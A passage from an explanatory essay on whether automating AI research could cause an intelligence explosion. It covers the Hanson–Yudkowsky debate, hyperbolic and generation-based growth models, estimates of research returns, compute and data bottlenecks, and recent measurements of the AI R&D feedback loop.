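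Hanson argued that the size of a lead depends mainly on how easily others can copy the leader. Humans pulled far ahead of chimpanzees because genes do not cross between species, so chimpanzees could not acquire the improvements. Farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads because their neighbours could learn by watching them. Yudkowsky answered that people could not install an AI's improved design in their own heads. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky had yet to argue clearly for this key point, and asked why an AI's discoveries wouldn't soon spread to other AIs.

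The speed of growth affects a leader's advantage more than Hanson allowed. He expected the first team to emulate a brain to be little more than a year ahead of its rivals. An economy that doubles every 15 years grows about 5% in a year, but one that doubled every month, as he forecast, would grow about 4,000-fold. A one-year lead would then be decisive unless rivals also learned to copy faster, or the leader could not grow without everyone else. Hanson relies partly on the second condition, since his leading team still has to deal with suppliers, customers and regulators, and might need months or years to win approval for its product.

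Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts to the debate, argued that one project might win without any intelligence explosion. The first team to emulate people could copy a few skilled and loyal ones until it had millions of expert workers with the same aims. A government that understood this would probably take over the project. Hanson doubted that the copies would stay united, since even twins fight and ideological movements split. Shulman replied that the team could test its workers' loyalty and regularly replace them with earlier saved versions.

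How far ahead one project gets is a separate question from what drives the growth. One group could gain control by using large numbers of ordinary minds, and an intelligence explosion could happen across a whole industry if its members kept learning from each other. Companies built the AI systems of the 2020s by training them on large amounts of data, not by hand-coding them or emulating brains. These companies depend on outside suppliers for their chips, which makes it harder for any of them to grow alone, as Hanson argued. But a company can keep a trained system secret and run many copies of it, the advantage that worried Shulman.

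## How feedback changes the shape of the curve

The speed of growth depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post from the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky worked through a simple case by asking what would happen to Moore's law if the engineers who design computer chips ran on those chips.

### Engineers who run on their own chips

Under Moore's law, computing speed, s, grows exponentially with time, t, or s = e^t in suitable units. Human engineers think at a constant speed, so calendar time and their working time have always passed at the same rate. We therefore can't tell from the historical record which of the two the growth depends on. Yudkowsky prefers working time because engineers cause the improvement.

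Now suppose that the engineers are emulated brains, or uploads, and that they always use the newest chips. Write y for their total working time. Each calendar year gives them s years of work, so dy/dt = s. If speed is exponential in working time, then s = e^y, and therefore:

dy/dt = e^y

The solution is y = −ln(C − t), where C depends on the starting point. Speed equals 1/(C − t), and both speed and working time become infinite at t = C. Speed now grows hyperbolically instead of exponentially, although the engineers learn no more from a year of work than they did before.

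Yudkowsky assumes that doubling chip speed takes 18 months of work. If the engineers run on the chips and upgrade only after each doubling, the doublings take 18 months, 9 months, 4.5 months and so on, and the series ends at month 36. If they upgrade continuously, it ends at month 26. Human engineers would have made chips only 2.7 times as fast by month 26.

The same substitution works for any research curve. If speed rose only with the square of working time, dy/dt would be proportional to y², and y would still reach infinity in finite time. If speed rose in proportion to working time, growth would be exponential. Feedback would also shorten any period of stagnation. Yudkowsky imagines human engineers making no progress from 2020 to 2030. Uploads who started at human speed in 2008 would be running 256 times as fast when they reached the same obstacle, so ten years of work would take them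 two weeks.

### A test for a strong loop

Moore's law may already include some of this feedback, since chip engineers use computers, but Yudkowsky thought the effect was small. He imagined giving Intel's engineers computers from 2018, sealed so that they could not copy the design, and guessed that a doubling would then take about 17 months instead of 18. Ten years of Moore's law is roughly a hundredfold improvement, so on this guess each doubling of computing power speeds up chip design by less than 1%. By contrast, uploads who received chips six doublings ahead of their own would work 64 times as fast.

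The figure for Intel is a guess. One commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on hardware from 1998. Yudkowsky replied that Intel could link many old machines together, though he acknowledged that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be harder. The effect would probably be stronger in AI research than in chip design, since much of AI research is running experiments on computers.

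Hanson complained in the comments that the model was "extremely stark" and left out what even the simplest growth models include. He also pointed out that growth factors can reinforce one another in a loop without making growth accelerate. Yudkowsky had assumed away most of the usual obstacles by having the model's customers and investors run on the chips too, and by giving its engineers robots that sped up along with them. He did not consider these assumptions realistic, and he agreed that a loop stalls if its research curve goes flat.

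Hanson left out investment, among other factors, although he had modelled it ten years earlier in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998). In Sandberg's summary of that model, people's preference for spending now rather than later normally limits investment. Growth can enter a much faster mode only when returns are so high that people save most of what they have, and total wealth limits investment instead.

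### Adding money and human researchers

An older model had already included spending. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, supposed that machines had become as capable as human computer scientists and asked how fast the research community would then grow. Write c for the size of the community, people and machines together, with the human community counted as 1. Write x for the computing power that a dollar buys, and R for yearly spending on machine researchers. His two equations are:

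- dc/dt = Rx, so the community grows faster when computing is cheaper.
- d(ln x)/dt = kc, so computing gets cheaper faster when the community is larger.

He set k at 0.173, which means that people alone would double computing power per dollar every four years. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives d²c/dt² = kc(dc/dt). Integrating that, with c and x both 1 at the start, gives:

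dc/dt = k(c² − 1)/2 + R

The community's growth rate eventually becomes proportional to the square of its size, so it reaches infinity in a finite time at any positive level of spending. Solomonoff calculates that this takes 4.6 years when R is 1, meaning that a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.5. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long because people keep making computers cheaper in the meantime.

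He guessed that hardware with the power of a brain cost $10 million in 1985 and that ten thousand such machines would match the human community. After forty years of falling prices, the ten thousand machines would cost $100 million in total, and with spending of $10 million a year, the curve would reach infinity about 11 years later, in the mid-2030s. He did not believe growth would actually become infinite, but he thought the community was very likely to grow a hundredfold in those 11 years. He considered the weakest assumption to be that computing would keep getting cheaper through technologies nobody had yet discovered.

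In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec added human labour to the loop. W again stands for knowledge and V for computing speed, and each innovation multiplies speed, as Kurzweil assumed, so V = e^W. If only people do research, dW/dt = 1 and speed follows Moore's law. If people keep working at that pace while computers contribute in proportion to their speed, dW/dt = 1 + V. The solution is V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1), which reaches infinity at t = 0.

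In this model, the machines' share of research, V/(1 + V), equals e^t, so it doubles in the time people alone would need to double computing speed. Under the table's assumption, that is two years.

| Machines' share of research | Time left before infinity | Pace of research compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13 years | 1.01 times |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 2 years | 2 times |
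| 90% | 3.6 months | 10 times |
| 99% | 11 days | 100 times |

The pace would look like ordinary Moore's law until the last few years, but a forecaster who tracked the machines' share would have more than a decade of warning. The table assumes that knowledge gets no harder to find.

Hanson (1999) quotes Hal Finney raising that objection in the mailing-list post *Re: Hans Moravec*. Finney expected diminishing returns and losses from coordinating ever more computers and people. Moravec himself called V = e^W "surely too optimistic" because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of adding to it. He tried weaker rules and found that V = W² still reaches infinity in finite time, while V = W gives only exponential growth.

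### The growth exponent

Economists usually model these cases with one formula, dA/dt = kA^p, in which the growth exponent p sets how steeply the rate of progress rises with the level of technology, A. The time A takes to double is proportional to A^(1−p), so each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. In every case in the table, the first doubling takes one year.

| p | Kind of growth | Each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings take | Infinity after |
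|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | linear | twice as long | 1,023 years | never |
| 0.5 | quadratic | 1.41 times as long | 75 years | never |
| 1 | exponential | the same | 10 years | never |
| 1.1 | hyperbolic | 0.93 times as long | 7.5 years | 14.9 years |
| 1.5 | hyperbolic | 0.71 times as long | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 2 | hyperbolic | half as long | 2 years | 2 years |

Any p above 1 leads to infinity, but it may take a very long time. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, wrote the exponent as (n + 1)/n and found that infinity comes at time n, which gets later without limit as the exponent falls towards 1. If better computers were the only thing changing the pace of chip design, Yudkowsky's guess about Intel would give p = 1.01 and put infinity about 175 years away.

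Some economists regard p above 1 as impossible, since it predicts infinite knowledge. Sandberg describes an argument that values below 1 also fail, because they imply that knowledge was zero at some past date, so p must be exactly 1. He rejects the argument because a growth model need not hold for all time.

### When ideas get harder to find

The philosopher Toby Ord sets out where p comes from in recent models of AI research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

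dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is their basic productivity. The other two constants measure the difficulties that Finney had in mind:

- λ allows for duplicated effort. It is normally at most 1. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers working at the same time make progress only 1.5 times as fast.
- β allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, a fixed number of researchers achieves half the growth rate after technology has improved fourfold.

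Solomonoff thought that machines might avoid duplicating effort. In an afterthought to his article, he suggested that the parts of one large machine could share everything they knew, so doubling its size would more than double its output. That would put λ above 1.

If the number of researchers stays constant, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so A's percentage growth rate falls over time. Jones's economy gets steady exponential growth only because its number of researchers also grows exponentially.

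Now let AI do the research. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the amount of computing hardware, so that the number of AI researchers is L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δC^λ A^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With hardware held constant, this is the earlier formula with p = 1 + λ − β. Closing the loop adds λ to the exponent. This increase comes from a change in who does the research, so its size doesn't depend on how fast technology was improving beforehand.

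This exponent is above 1 when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when λ/β is greater than 1. The ratio λ/β is also r, the number of times the level doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. This follows from rearranging Jones's equation so that everything involving A is on one side, then integrating. Once growth has gone on for a while, A^β is proportional to the running total of L^λ. If L has been growing exponentially, that total is proportional to L^λ, so A is proportional to L^(λ/β). Cumulative research input is also proportional to L, so when it doubles once, A doubles λ/β times.

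For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, then r is 1.5, p is 1.2, and each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.75, p is 0.8, and each doubling takes 15% longer. But r alone does not determine how quickly doubling times change. With λ at 0.9 and β at 0.6, r is again 1.5 but p is 1.3, so each doubling takes 19% less time. Estimates of r can therefore show which side of the threshold AI research is on, but not how abrupt the result would be.

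Ord calls what this model describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because A measures how cheaply AI does research, not how intelligent it is. He treats the model as something like a lower bound, since the machines could also work on becoming more intelligent.

### Faster than exponential, but finite

Under the formula dA/dt = kA^p, all growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time. Ord shows that other formulas behave differently. Suppose dA/dt = f(A), where f is any positive function. A small gain dA takes time dA/f(A), so the time to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level upwards. Growth is singular if this integral is finite; otherwise A stays finite at every date, though it may still rise faster than any exponential.

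The rule dA/dt = A log A produces a double exponential, which stays finite at any given time. Ord justifies the rule much as Kurzweil did, with AI researchers in place of Internet users. If the logarithm is squared, A reaches infinity in finite time. A table in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which Forethought published on 28 August 2026, lists finite cases such as A log A between A, which gives exponential growth, and A^1.001, which already gives a singularity. This range is narrow, and Ord would consider it little more than a curiosity if improvement were continuous.

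But one AI system has to design and train the next, and Ord argues that the time each generation takes is decisive. Suppose the level, A, starts at 1 and each generation adds A² to it. If improvement were continuous, with dA/dt = A², the level would be infinite at time 1. If each generation takes one unit of time, the level is only 2 at time 1, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million at time 5. This growth is extremely fast, but the level stays finite at any given time because only a finite number of generations have passed, each adding a finite amount.

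Singular growth therefore needs infinitely many generations in a finite time, so the generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough for the total to stay finite. If the generations take 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total is two years. If they take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit, and only about 12,000 generations fit into ten years. Ord proves that growth in this kind of model is singular if and only if the generation times have a finite sum and the level rises without limit as the generations continue. The gain in each generation can even shrink, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast.

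Ord illustrates this with two loops. In the first, each generation multiplies the current level, A, by 2^A, and the nth generation takes 1/n years. In the second, the nth generation adds only 1/n to the level but takes 1/n^1.01 years. Only the second loop is singular, meaning that it reaches infinity in a finite time. If both start at level 1, the first loop's level has 620 digits after 25 months, although it never reaches infinity. The second loop gains about 10 in ten years and takes a century to reach infinity. Whether growth is singular is therefore a very poor guide to how dramatic it would be over any period that people care about.

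Generation time and doubling time are different. A generation that takes two months and quadruples the level has the same doubling time as one that takes a month and doubles it. If generations stay two months long but the factor by which each multiplies the level grows without limit, the doubling time falls towards zero, but the level still can't become infinite in a finite time.

The weak point in this analysis is that AI research has many loops of different lengths. Researchers can change the software around a model in seconds, retrain the model in months, and replace chip-making technology in decades. Forethought similarly expects the shortest delays in software and the longest in building chip factories. Ord accepts that some loops are very short, but thinks those would soon run out of improvements if nothing else changed. That is plausible for software that only organises how a fixed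 model works, but less certain for a research process that combines many short loops with occasional long ones.

### Why a few measurements can't settle it

Suppose the monthly growth rate of some measure of AI is 10% in month 1, 20% in month 2 and 30% in month 3. Ord notes that if this pattern continued, the level would follow e^(0.05t²), where t is the time in months. This is faster than exponential growth but never reaches infinity. A hyperbola with growth rates of 10%, 15% and 30% in the same months would reach infinity in month 4. Yet in month 3, the first curve would be at 1.57 times its starting level and the hyperbola at 1.52 times, a gap of about 3% that ordinary measurement error could easily hide.

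More data would help only up to a point, because whether the total time to infinity is finite depends on what happens at every later level, and faster growth later can offset slow growth at one stage. Ord therefore treats a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against. He also recommends tracking generation times and suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report them.

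The choice of measure affects the answer too. The Elo scale used for chess ratings is logarithmic, so each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten. A program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in Elo and exponentially in odds, and both descriptions are correct. A logarithmic scale can therefore turn super-exponential growth into slower growth, but it can't remove a true infinity, because if a quantity grows without limit by some date, so does its logarithm. This partly answers the worry that Chalmers and Thorstad raised about scales of intelligence.

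One measure of a change can become infinite when another only reaches its maximum. If a machine's reliability rises to 100%, its average time between failures becomes infinite, though nothing infinite has happened. Ord thinks that this applies to the *time horizon*, a widely used measure from METR, a group that tests AI systems. It is how long people take to do the tasks that an AI system completes successfully half the time. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on one kind of computer task, but the system might still be poor at learning from experience or having original ideas. Software efficiency has a similar weakness as a measure, since even unlimited efficiency might not help with work that nobody can grade automatically.

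### Floors and ceilings

Chalmers traces to Solomonoff the idea of a speed explosion, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, the level is 32 times its starting value at month 46.5 and would reach infinity at month 48 if the pattern continued. If the doublings can't get any shorter than 1.5 months, growth is exponential from then on and the level stays finite at month 48 and every later date.

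Suppose that no doubling can take less than one month, perhaps because a factory has to make the chips. The sixth doubling, which would otherwise take three weeks, then takes a month, and so does every doubling after it. From month 46.5, growth is an ordinary exponential, 24 times as fast as at the start. The table shows the results after five years for different minimum doubling times, counting only completed doublings.

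| Shortest possible doubling | Floor takes effect | Level at month 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months (no speed-up) | from the start | 4 |
| 12 months | month 36 | 16 |
| 6 months | month 42 | 64 |
| 3 months | month 45 | 512 |
| 1 month | month 46.5 | 262,144 |
| none | never | infinite at month 48 |

A ceiling on the level of intelligence would eventually stop growth. The laws of physics leave a lot of room. Sandberg puts the maximum information in a one-kilogram object a metre across at about 10⁴³ bits, and notes that expansion into space can increase resources no faster than the cube of time. Ord lists much lower limits, including what silicon chips can do, what neural networks can do with a given amount of computing, and what the available training data contain. An intelligence explosion might therefore end well short of the best possible mind, and two explosions might end at different levels.

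A high ceiling does little to slow the approach. The hyperbolic technology from the beginning starts at level 1, follows dA/dt = 0.1A² and reaches infinity at year 10. Multiplying its rate by (1 − A/1,000) adds a ceiling at level 1,000. The level still passes 10 at about year 9.0, reaches 500 just after year 10, and is within 1% of the ceiling by year 10.1.

Ord combines both limits to describe a likely course for an intelligence explosion, if one happens. Progress begins as an exponential at human speed, accelerates as AI shortens the generations, settles into a much faster exponential when they can shrink no further, and levels off at a ceiling. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he considered an intelligence explosion credible but thought that self-improving AI probably would not cause one.

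The main difficulty for the accelerating-change account is that progress could follow a stable exponential both before and after AI takes over the research, so finding one afterwards would not show that the old trend had continued. In the example with a one-month floor, the doubling time starts at 24 months and ends at one month. The final doubling time cannot be predicted from the initial one, because it depends on how quickly machines can build their successors and how much each successor improves on the last.

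The intelligence account still holds if the curve never reaches infinity, but it predicts a less dramatic change. With a floor of 12 months, AI that improves itself raises the level 16-fold in five years, where people would have managed fourfold. That would be a remarkable boom but hardly an explosion. Supporters of this account therefore have to argue about how long it takes to train a model, run an experiment or build a factory, as well as about levels. The danger does not depend on the shape of the curve, however. Ord notes that if AI merely made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

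## Do gains in AI outrun the growing difficulty of research?

A feedback loop in AI research speeds up only if each gain in software adds more than enough research effort to offset the rising difficulty of research. In the simplest models, this requires r to be above 1, meaning that doubling cumulative research input more than doubles the level of technology. Nobody has yet observed a research field running without people, so economists have to infer r from periods when people did the research.

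### Eighteen times as many researchers

Research does get harder. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared progress in various industries, products and firms with the research effort behind it. In every case, effort was rising and progress per researcher was falling. In their best-known example, Moore's law, doubling the density of computer chips on the usual schedule had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

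A falling yield shows that ideas are getting harder to find. It does not show whether they get harder faster than technology improves, though it is often taken as evidence against an intelligence explosion. When progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. Over roughly 45 years, the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while chip density doubled about 22 times. On these figures, r for chip density is about 5. If density had doubled only twice, r would be about one half.

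No explosion followed, because denser chips did not produce more chip engineers. An r above 1 leads to acceleration only if doubling the level also doubles the research workforce, as it would if AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips. With efficiency tripling every year, this workforce would grow a hundredfold in about four years. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

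### Estimates of r for software

To estimate r for software, economists need records of how much the software improved and how much research went into it. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho assembled such records for five kinds of program in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024).

| Kind of software | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess (the Stockfish program) | 0.825 |
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 |
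| Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers, which look for values that make a logical formula true | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, a method for allocating resources | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The ranges are 90% intervals. Chess has the best data, and its estimate is below 1. Only the range for SAT solvers lies wholly above 1, and those programs are far from modern AI. Erdil and his co-authors warn that dividing one growth rate by the other probably gives much too high a figure for chess. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, summarises their results as returns of about 1.25. It uses this figure to estimate how quickly software ideas get harder to find, and allows for roughly tenfold uncertainty in that estimate.

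In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compare software progress with the number of human researchers in each field and conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. In their model, the first AI systems that could do all of AI development might then create dramatically more advanced ones within months, even on a fixed stock of chips. However, the comparison leaves out the chips that the human researchers used. If extra computing power produced some of the progress, attributing all of it to researchers makes the estimate of r too high.

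In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Parker Whitfill made newer estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lay above 1, but the ranges extended below it, and they called their measures of both research input and output very imperfect. Chan and colleagues give the central estimates as 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half if r stayed at these levels after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared. Ho and Whitfill concluded more modestly that a software explosion is hard to rule out and that the debate needs experiments.

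Forecasts of how fast an intelligence explosion would be have even weaker foundations. A commenter on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* complained that half the inputs to one of its estimates were guesses by five employees of AI companies. The commenter worried that readers would mistake formal presentation for evidence, but did not object to guessing itself.

Even a well-measured r above 1 might not be enough for a singularity. The usual models assume that adding enough researchers at once can make progress arbitrarily fast. The economist Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. His example is doubling the productivity of a robot factory. Today's engineers couldn't do it in ten minutes, however many joined the team, because they have to find, install and test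 improvements, and some tests must wait for the results of others.

Trammell therefore adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. Better tools for dividing up and coordinating work raise this limit. If it rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual result holds. If it rises more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may make growth permanently faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. We can learn little about this limit from past growth rates, because there were usually too few human researchers to reach it. The old test can still rule out an explosion, since software that improved more slowly than research effort grew would not explode in Trammell's model either.

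### More researchers on the same chips

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes chips. If a company could suddenly run a million automated researchers but had no more chips for experiments than before, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

The elasticity of substitution, which Nordhaus applied to the whole economy, also matters for AI research. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to chips and a company responds by using 2% more chips per researcher, the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity is above 1, the company can make up for a shortage of chips with more researchers, perhaps by having them design experiments more carefully, but when it is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits progress.

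Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the r needed for an explosion depends on this elasticity. If the elasticity is above 1, r has to exceed 1, as before. If it is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1 divided by the researchers' share of spending, so r must be above 2 when half the money goes on chips. If it is below 1, no value of r is high enough as long as ideas keep getting harder to find. An explosion would then require conditions under which a fixed team of human researchers could also produce one, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

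They estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Wages and the price of computing changed over this period, and so did the amount of computing per employee. How strongly the second responded to the first gives the elasticity. They did the calculation in two ways:

- Counting research computing directly, they found an elasticity of 2.58. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies increased their use of it by more than enough to match.
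- Counting experiments close to the size of the largest current models, they found −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The largest models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment on that scale rose faster than wages, yet companies did not switch to using more researchers instead.

Suppose researchers and chips have equal weight, and the number of researchers rises a hundredfold while the number of chips stays the same. Research effort then rises about 35-fold if the elasticity is 2.58, but not at all if it is zero.

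Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu note that if the first method were right, allowing for the size of the largest models should not have changed the answer. They describe their results as qualitatively similar under several checks, but one change in how they calculate the price of computing lowers the first estimate from above the crucial value of 1 to 0.89. The second method has poorer data. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much computing each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI, a research group, that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs 10%. An error in the ratio would matter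 little if it were the same every year, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over the decade.

One reply to the bottleneck argument is that small experiments can predict what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales, and suggest that further research could improve the method. But in Whitfill and Wu's second model, extrapolation would remove the bottleneck only if AI kept getting better at it. There is also evidence that some improvements to algorithms help mainly in very large models. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms stop helping once they need more computing power than is available for training. Researchers could then keep finding better algorithms while AI systems stopped improving.

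A shortage of training data could cause a similar problem. Chan and colleagues report that the stock of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. AI systems can produce some of their own data in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check their answers. A computer can also check much of AI research, but biology often requires slow and expensive physical experiments.

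Work that only people can do limits research just as it limits the wider economy. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates how far research capacity could rise if AI had unlimited computing but people still had to do some of the tasks. If AI could do 90% of the tasks and all the human researchers moved to the remaining 10%, capacity would rise at most a hundredfold with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. With an elasticity of 0.2, the limit is about eighteenfold.

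Companies could also respond to a shortage of chips by buying more. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several kinds of research at once. Better software helps chip research, better chips help software research, and higher output pays for more of both. Growth becomes explosive when these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop is strong enough alone. In a simplified example, a software loop with a strength of 0.7 would die out on its own, because the threshold is 1. If selling better AI paid for enough chips and data to add another 0.4, the total would be 1.1 and growth would accelerate.

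In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues found that automating all software research and 5% of research elsewhere led to a singularity within six years, and that bottlenecks did not prevent this if automation advanced quickly enough. The simulation shows that the loops could together produce a singularity, but the date depends on how quickly investment turns into chips and data centers. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a press report that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

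The loops most likely to sustain acceleration also take longest to complete. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining accelerating progress alone. It gives 65% for the loop that also improves chip technology and 80% for the one that builds more chip factories.

### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop while people were still doing much of the work. They ask whether AI could keep progress accelerating with no increase in human researchers, computing or other outside inputs. Better software produces more capable AI, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better software. The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

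1. *The return to research effort*, which is r. They take it to be about 1, because both software efficiency and research effort seem to have been tripling each year.
2. *The gain in capability from more efficient software*. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests of AI. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. In the form the calculation uses, the number is 6.5.
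3. *The gain in research effort from one more point on the index*. This is the number they know least about.

The product exceeds 1 if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. The loop would therefore sustain itself if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's researchers at least 15% more productive.

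Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives the loop a strength of about 0.56. Reaching the threshold over those 16 points would have taken roughly a twelvefold gain.

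The fourfold figure is probably too high. It comes from a survey of the staff's own impressions, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate. Researchers' work is also only one part of AI research, so making them four times as productive raises total research effort less than fourfold. The survey concerned a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the 16 points may not be the right distance.

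But 9% is an average over a period in which AI went from little use to researchers to very useful. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each recent point would have been worth about 17%, above the threshold. If the true gain was only twofold, the same assumption gives about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit of each point is probably rising, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI has also reported that the share of its research computing used by its coding systems rose a hundredfold in six months. The average could therefore stay below the threshold for some time after recent gains had crossed it.

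The result also depends heavily on r. The table uses several published estimates, listed by Cunningham and colleagues, of how quickly AI software becomes more efficient. It keeps their assumption that research effort triples each year. The last column shows how much each point on the index would have to add to research effort.

| Estimated yearly gain in efficiency | r | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
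| 1.5-fold (initial training, small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (initial training, largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (initial training, their choice) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages of development) | 2.1 | 7% |

At a gain of 9% per point, the loop would already be strong enough under the highest of these estimates but far too weak under the lowest.

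Another way to estimate the gain per point suggests that the loop is weak. Cunningham and colleagues show that the gain should equal the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by the value of better AI relative to more AI. A 2023 study puts this relative value at 0.15 to 0.3. To reach the 15% threshold, running AI researchers would have to take up about half of all research spending if the value is 0.3, and slightly more than all of it if the value is 0.15. But the study is old, and it might miss cases in which a more capable system can do something that no number of weaker ones could.

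Acceleration could also begin and then stop. Suppose a training process has two steps that cost the same amount, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step became free, the process would still cost half as much as before, so efficiency could at most double. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves algorithms to a robot that helps pick apples, because many observers think AI finds only the low-hanging fruit. AI could also become very good at improving algorithms without getting much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues expect this narrow acceleration to come first and to mainly affect tasks that a computer can check.

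METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note by two of the paper's authors, calls the calculation "very loose" and a first draft. They do not find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming and cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration. The finding that the loop is still too weak is therefore a reasonable best guess, but it is much less certain than the comparison of 9% with 15% suggests.

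### Thorstad and Chollet on diminishing returns

Thorstad argues that the singularity hypothesis depends on implausible assumptions about growth, because ideas get harder to find, parts of a system that are hard to improve hold back the rest, and physical resources are limited. He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. In chess and weather forecasting, for instance, exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly linear improvement.

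His point that ideas get harder to find has to be weighed against the growth in research effort, and in software either could be rising faster. His point about bottlenecks is stronger, because an elasticity of substitution below 1 would stop a software explosion however high the returns to research were.

His point about hardware is correct, but it is a weaker objection than it seems. Scores on the Epoch index also rise steadily while computing grows exponentially, yet the strength of the loop depends on how much more research a better system can do, not on how many points it gains. If Epoch made each point half as large, doubling efficiency would add twice as many points, but each point would add half as much to research effort, so the total gain in research effort would stay the same.

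Thorstad also says that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and he has the better case on this point. For machines to become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, returns would have to stay high through many successive doublings, and all the estimates of r come from a short period of human research. Supporters can correctly reply that even a few very fast doublings would matter a great deal, but that is a weaker claim than the one Thorstad criticises.

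In his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet argues more broadly that engineers could not simply increase intelligence as if it were contained in a brain, because what people can do depends on their bodies, their surroundings and above all the knowledge and tools of their civilisation. No single human brain can design a better one, and he sees no reason to expect a single machine to design a better machine. He also points out that science already improves itself by producing tools for more research, yet it has made roughly linear progress with exponentially growing resources. The first people in a field make the easiest discoveries, and a larger field needs more training and coordination.

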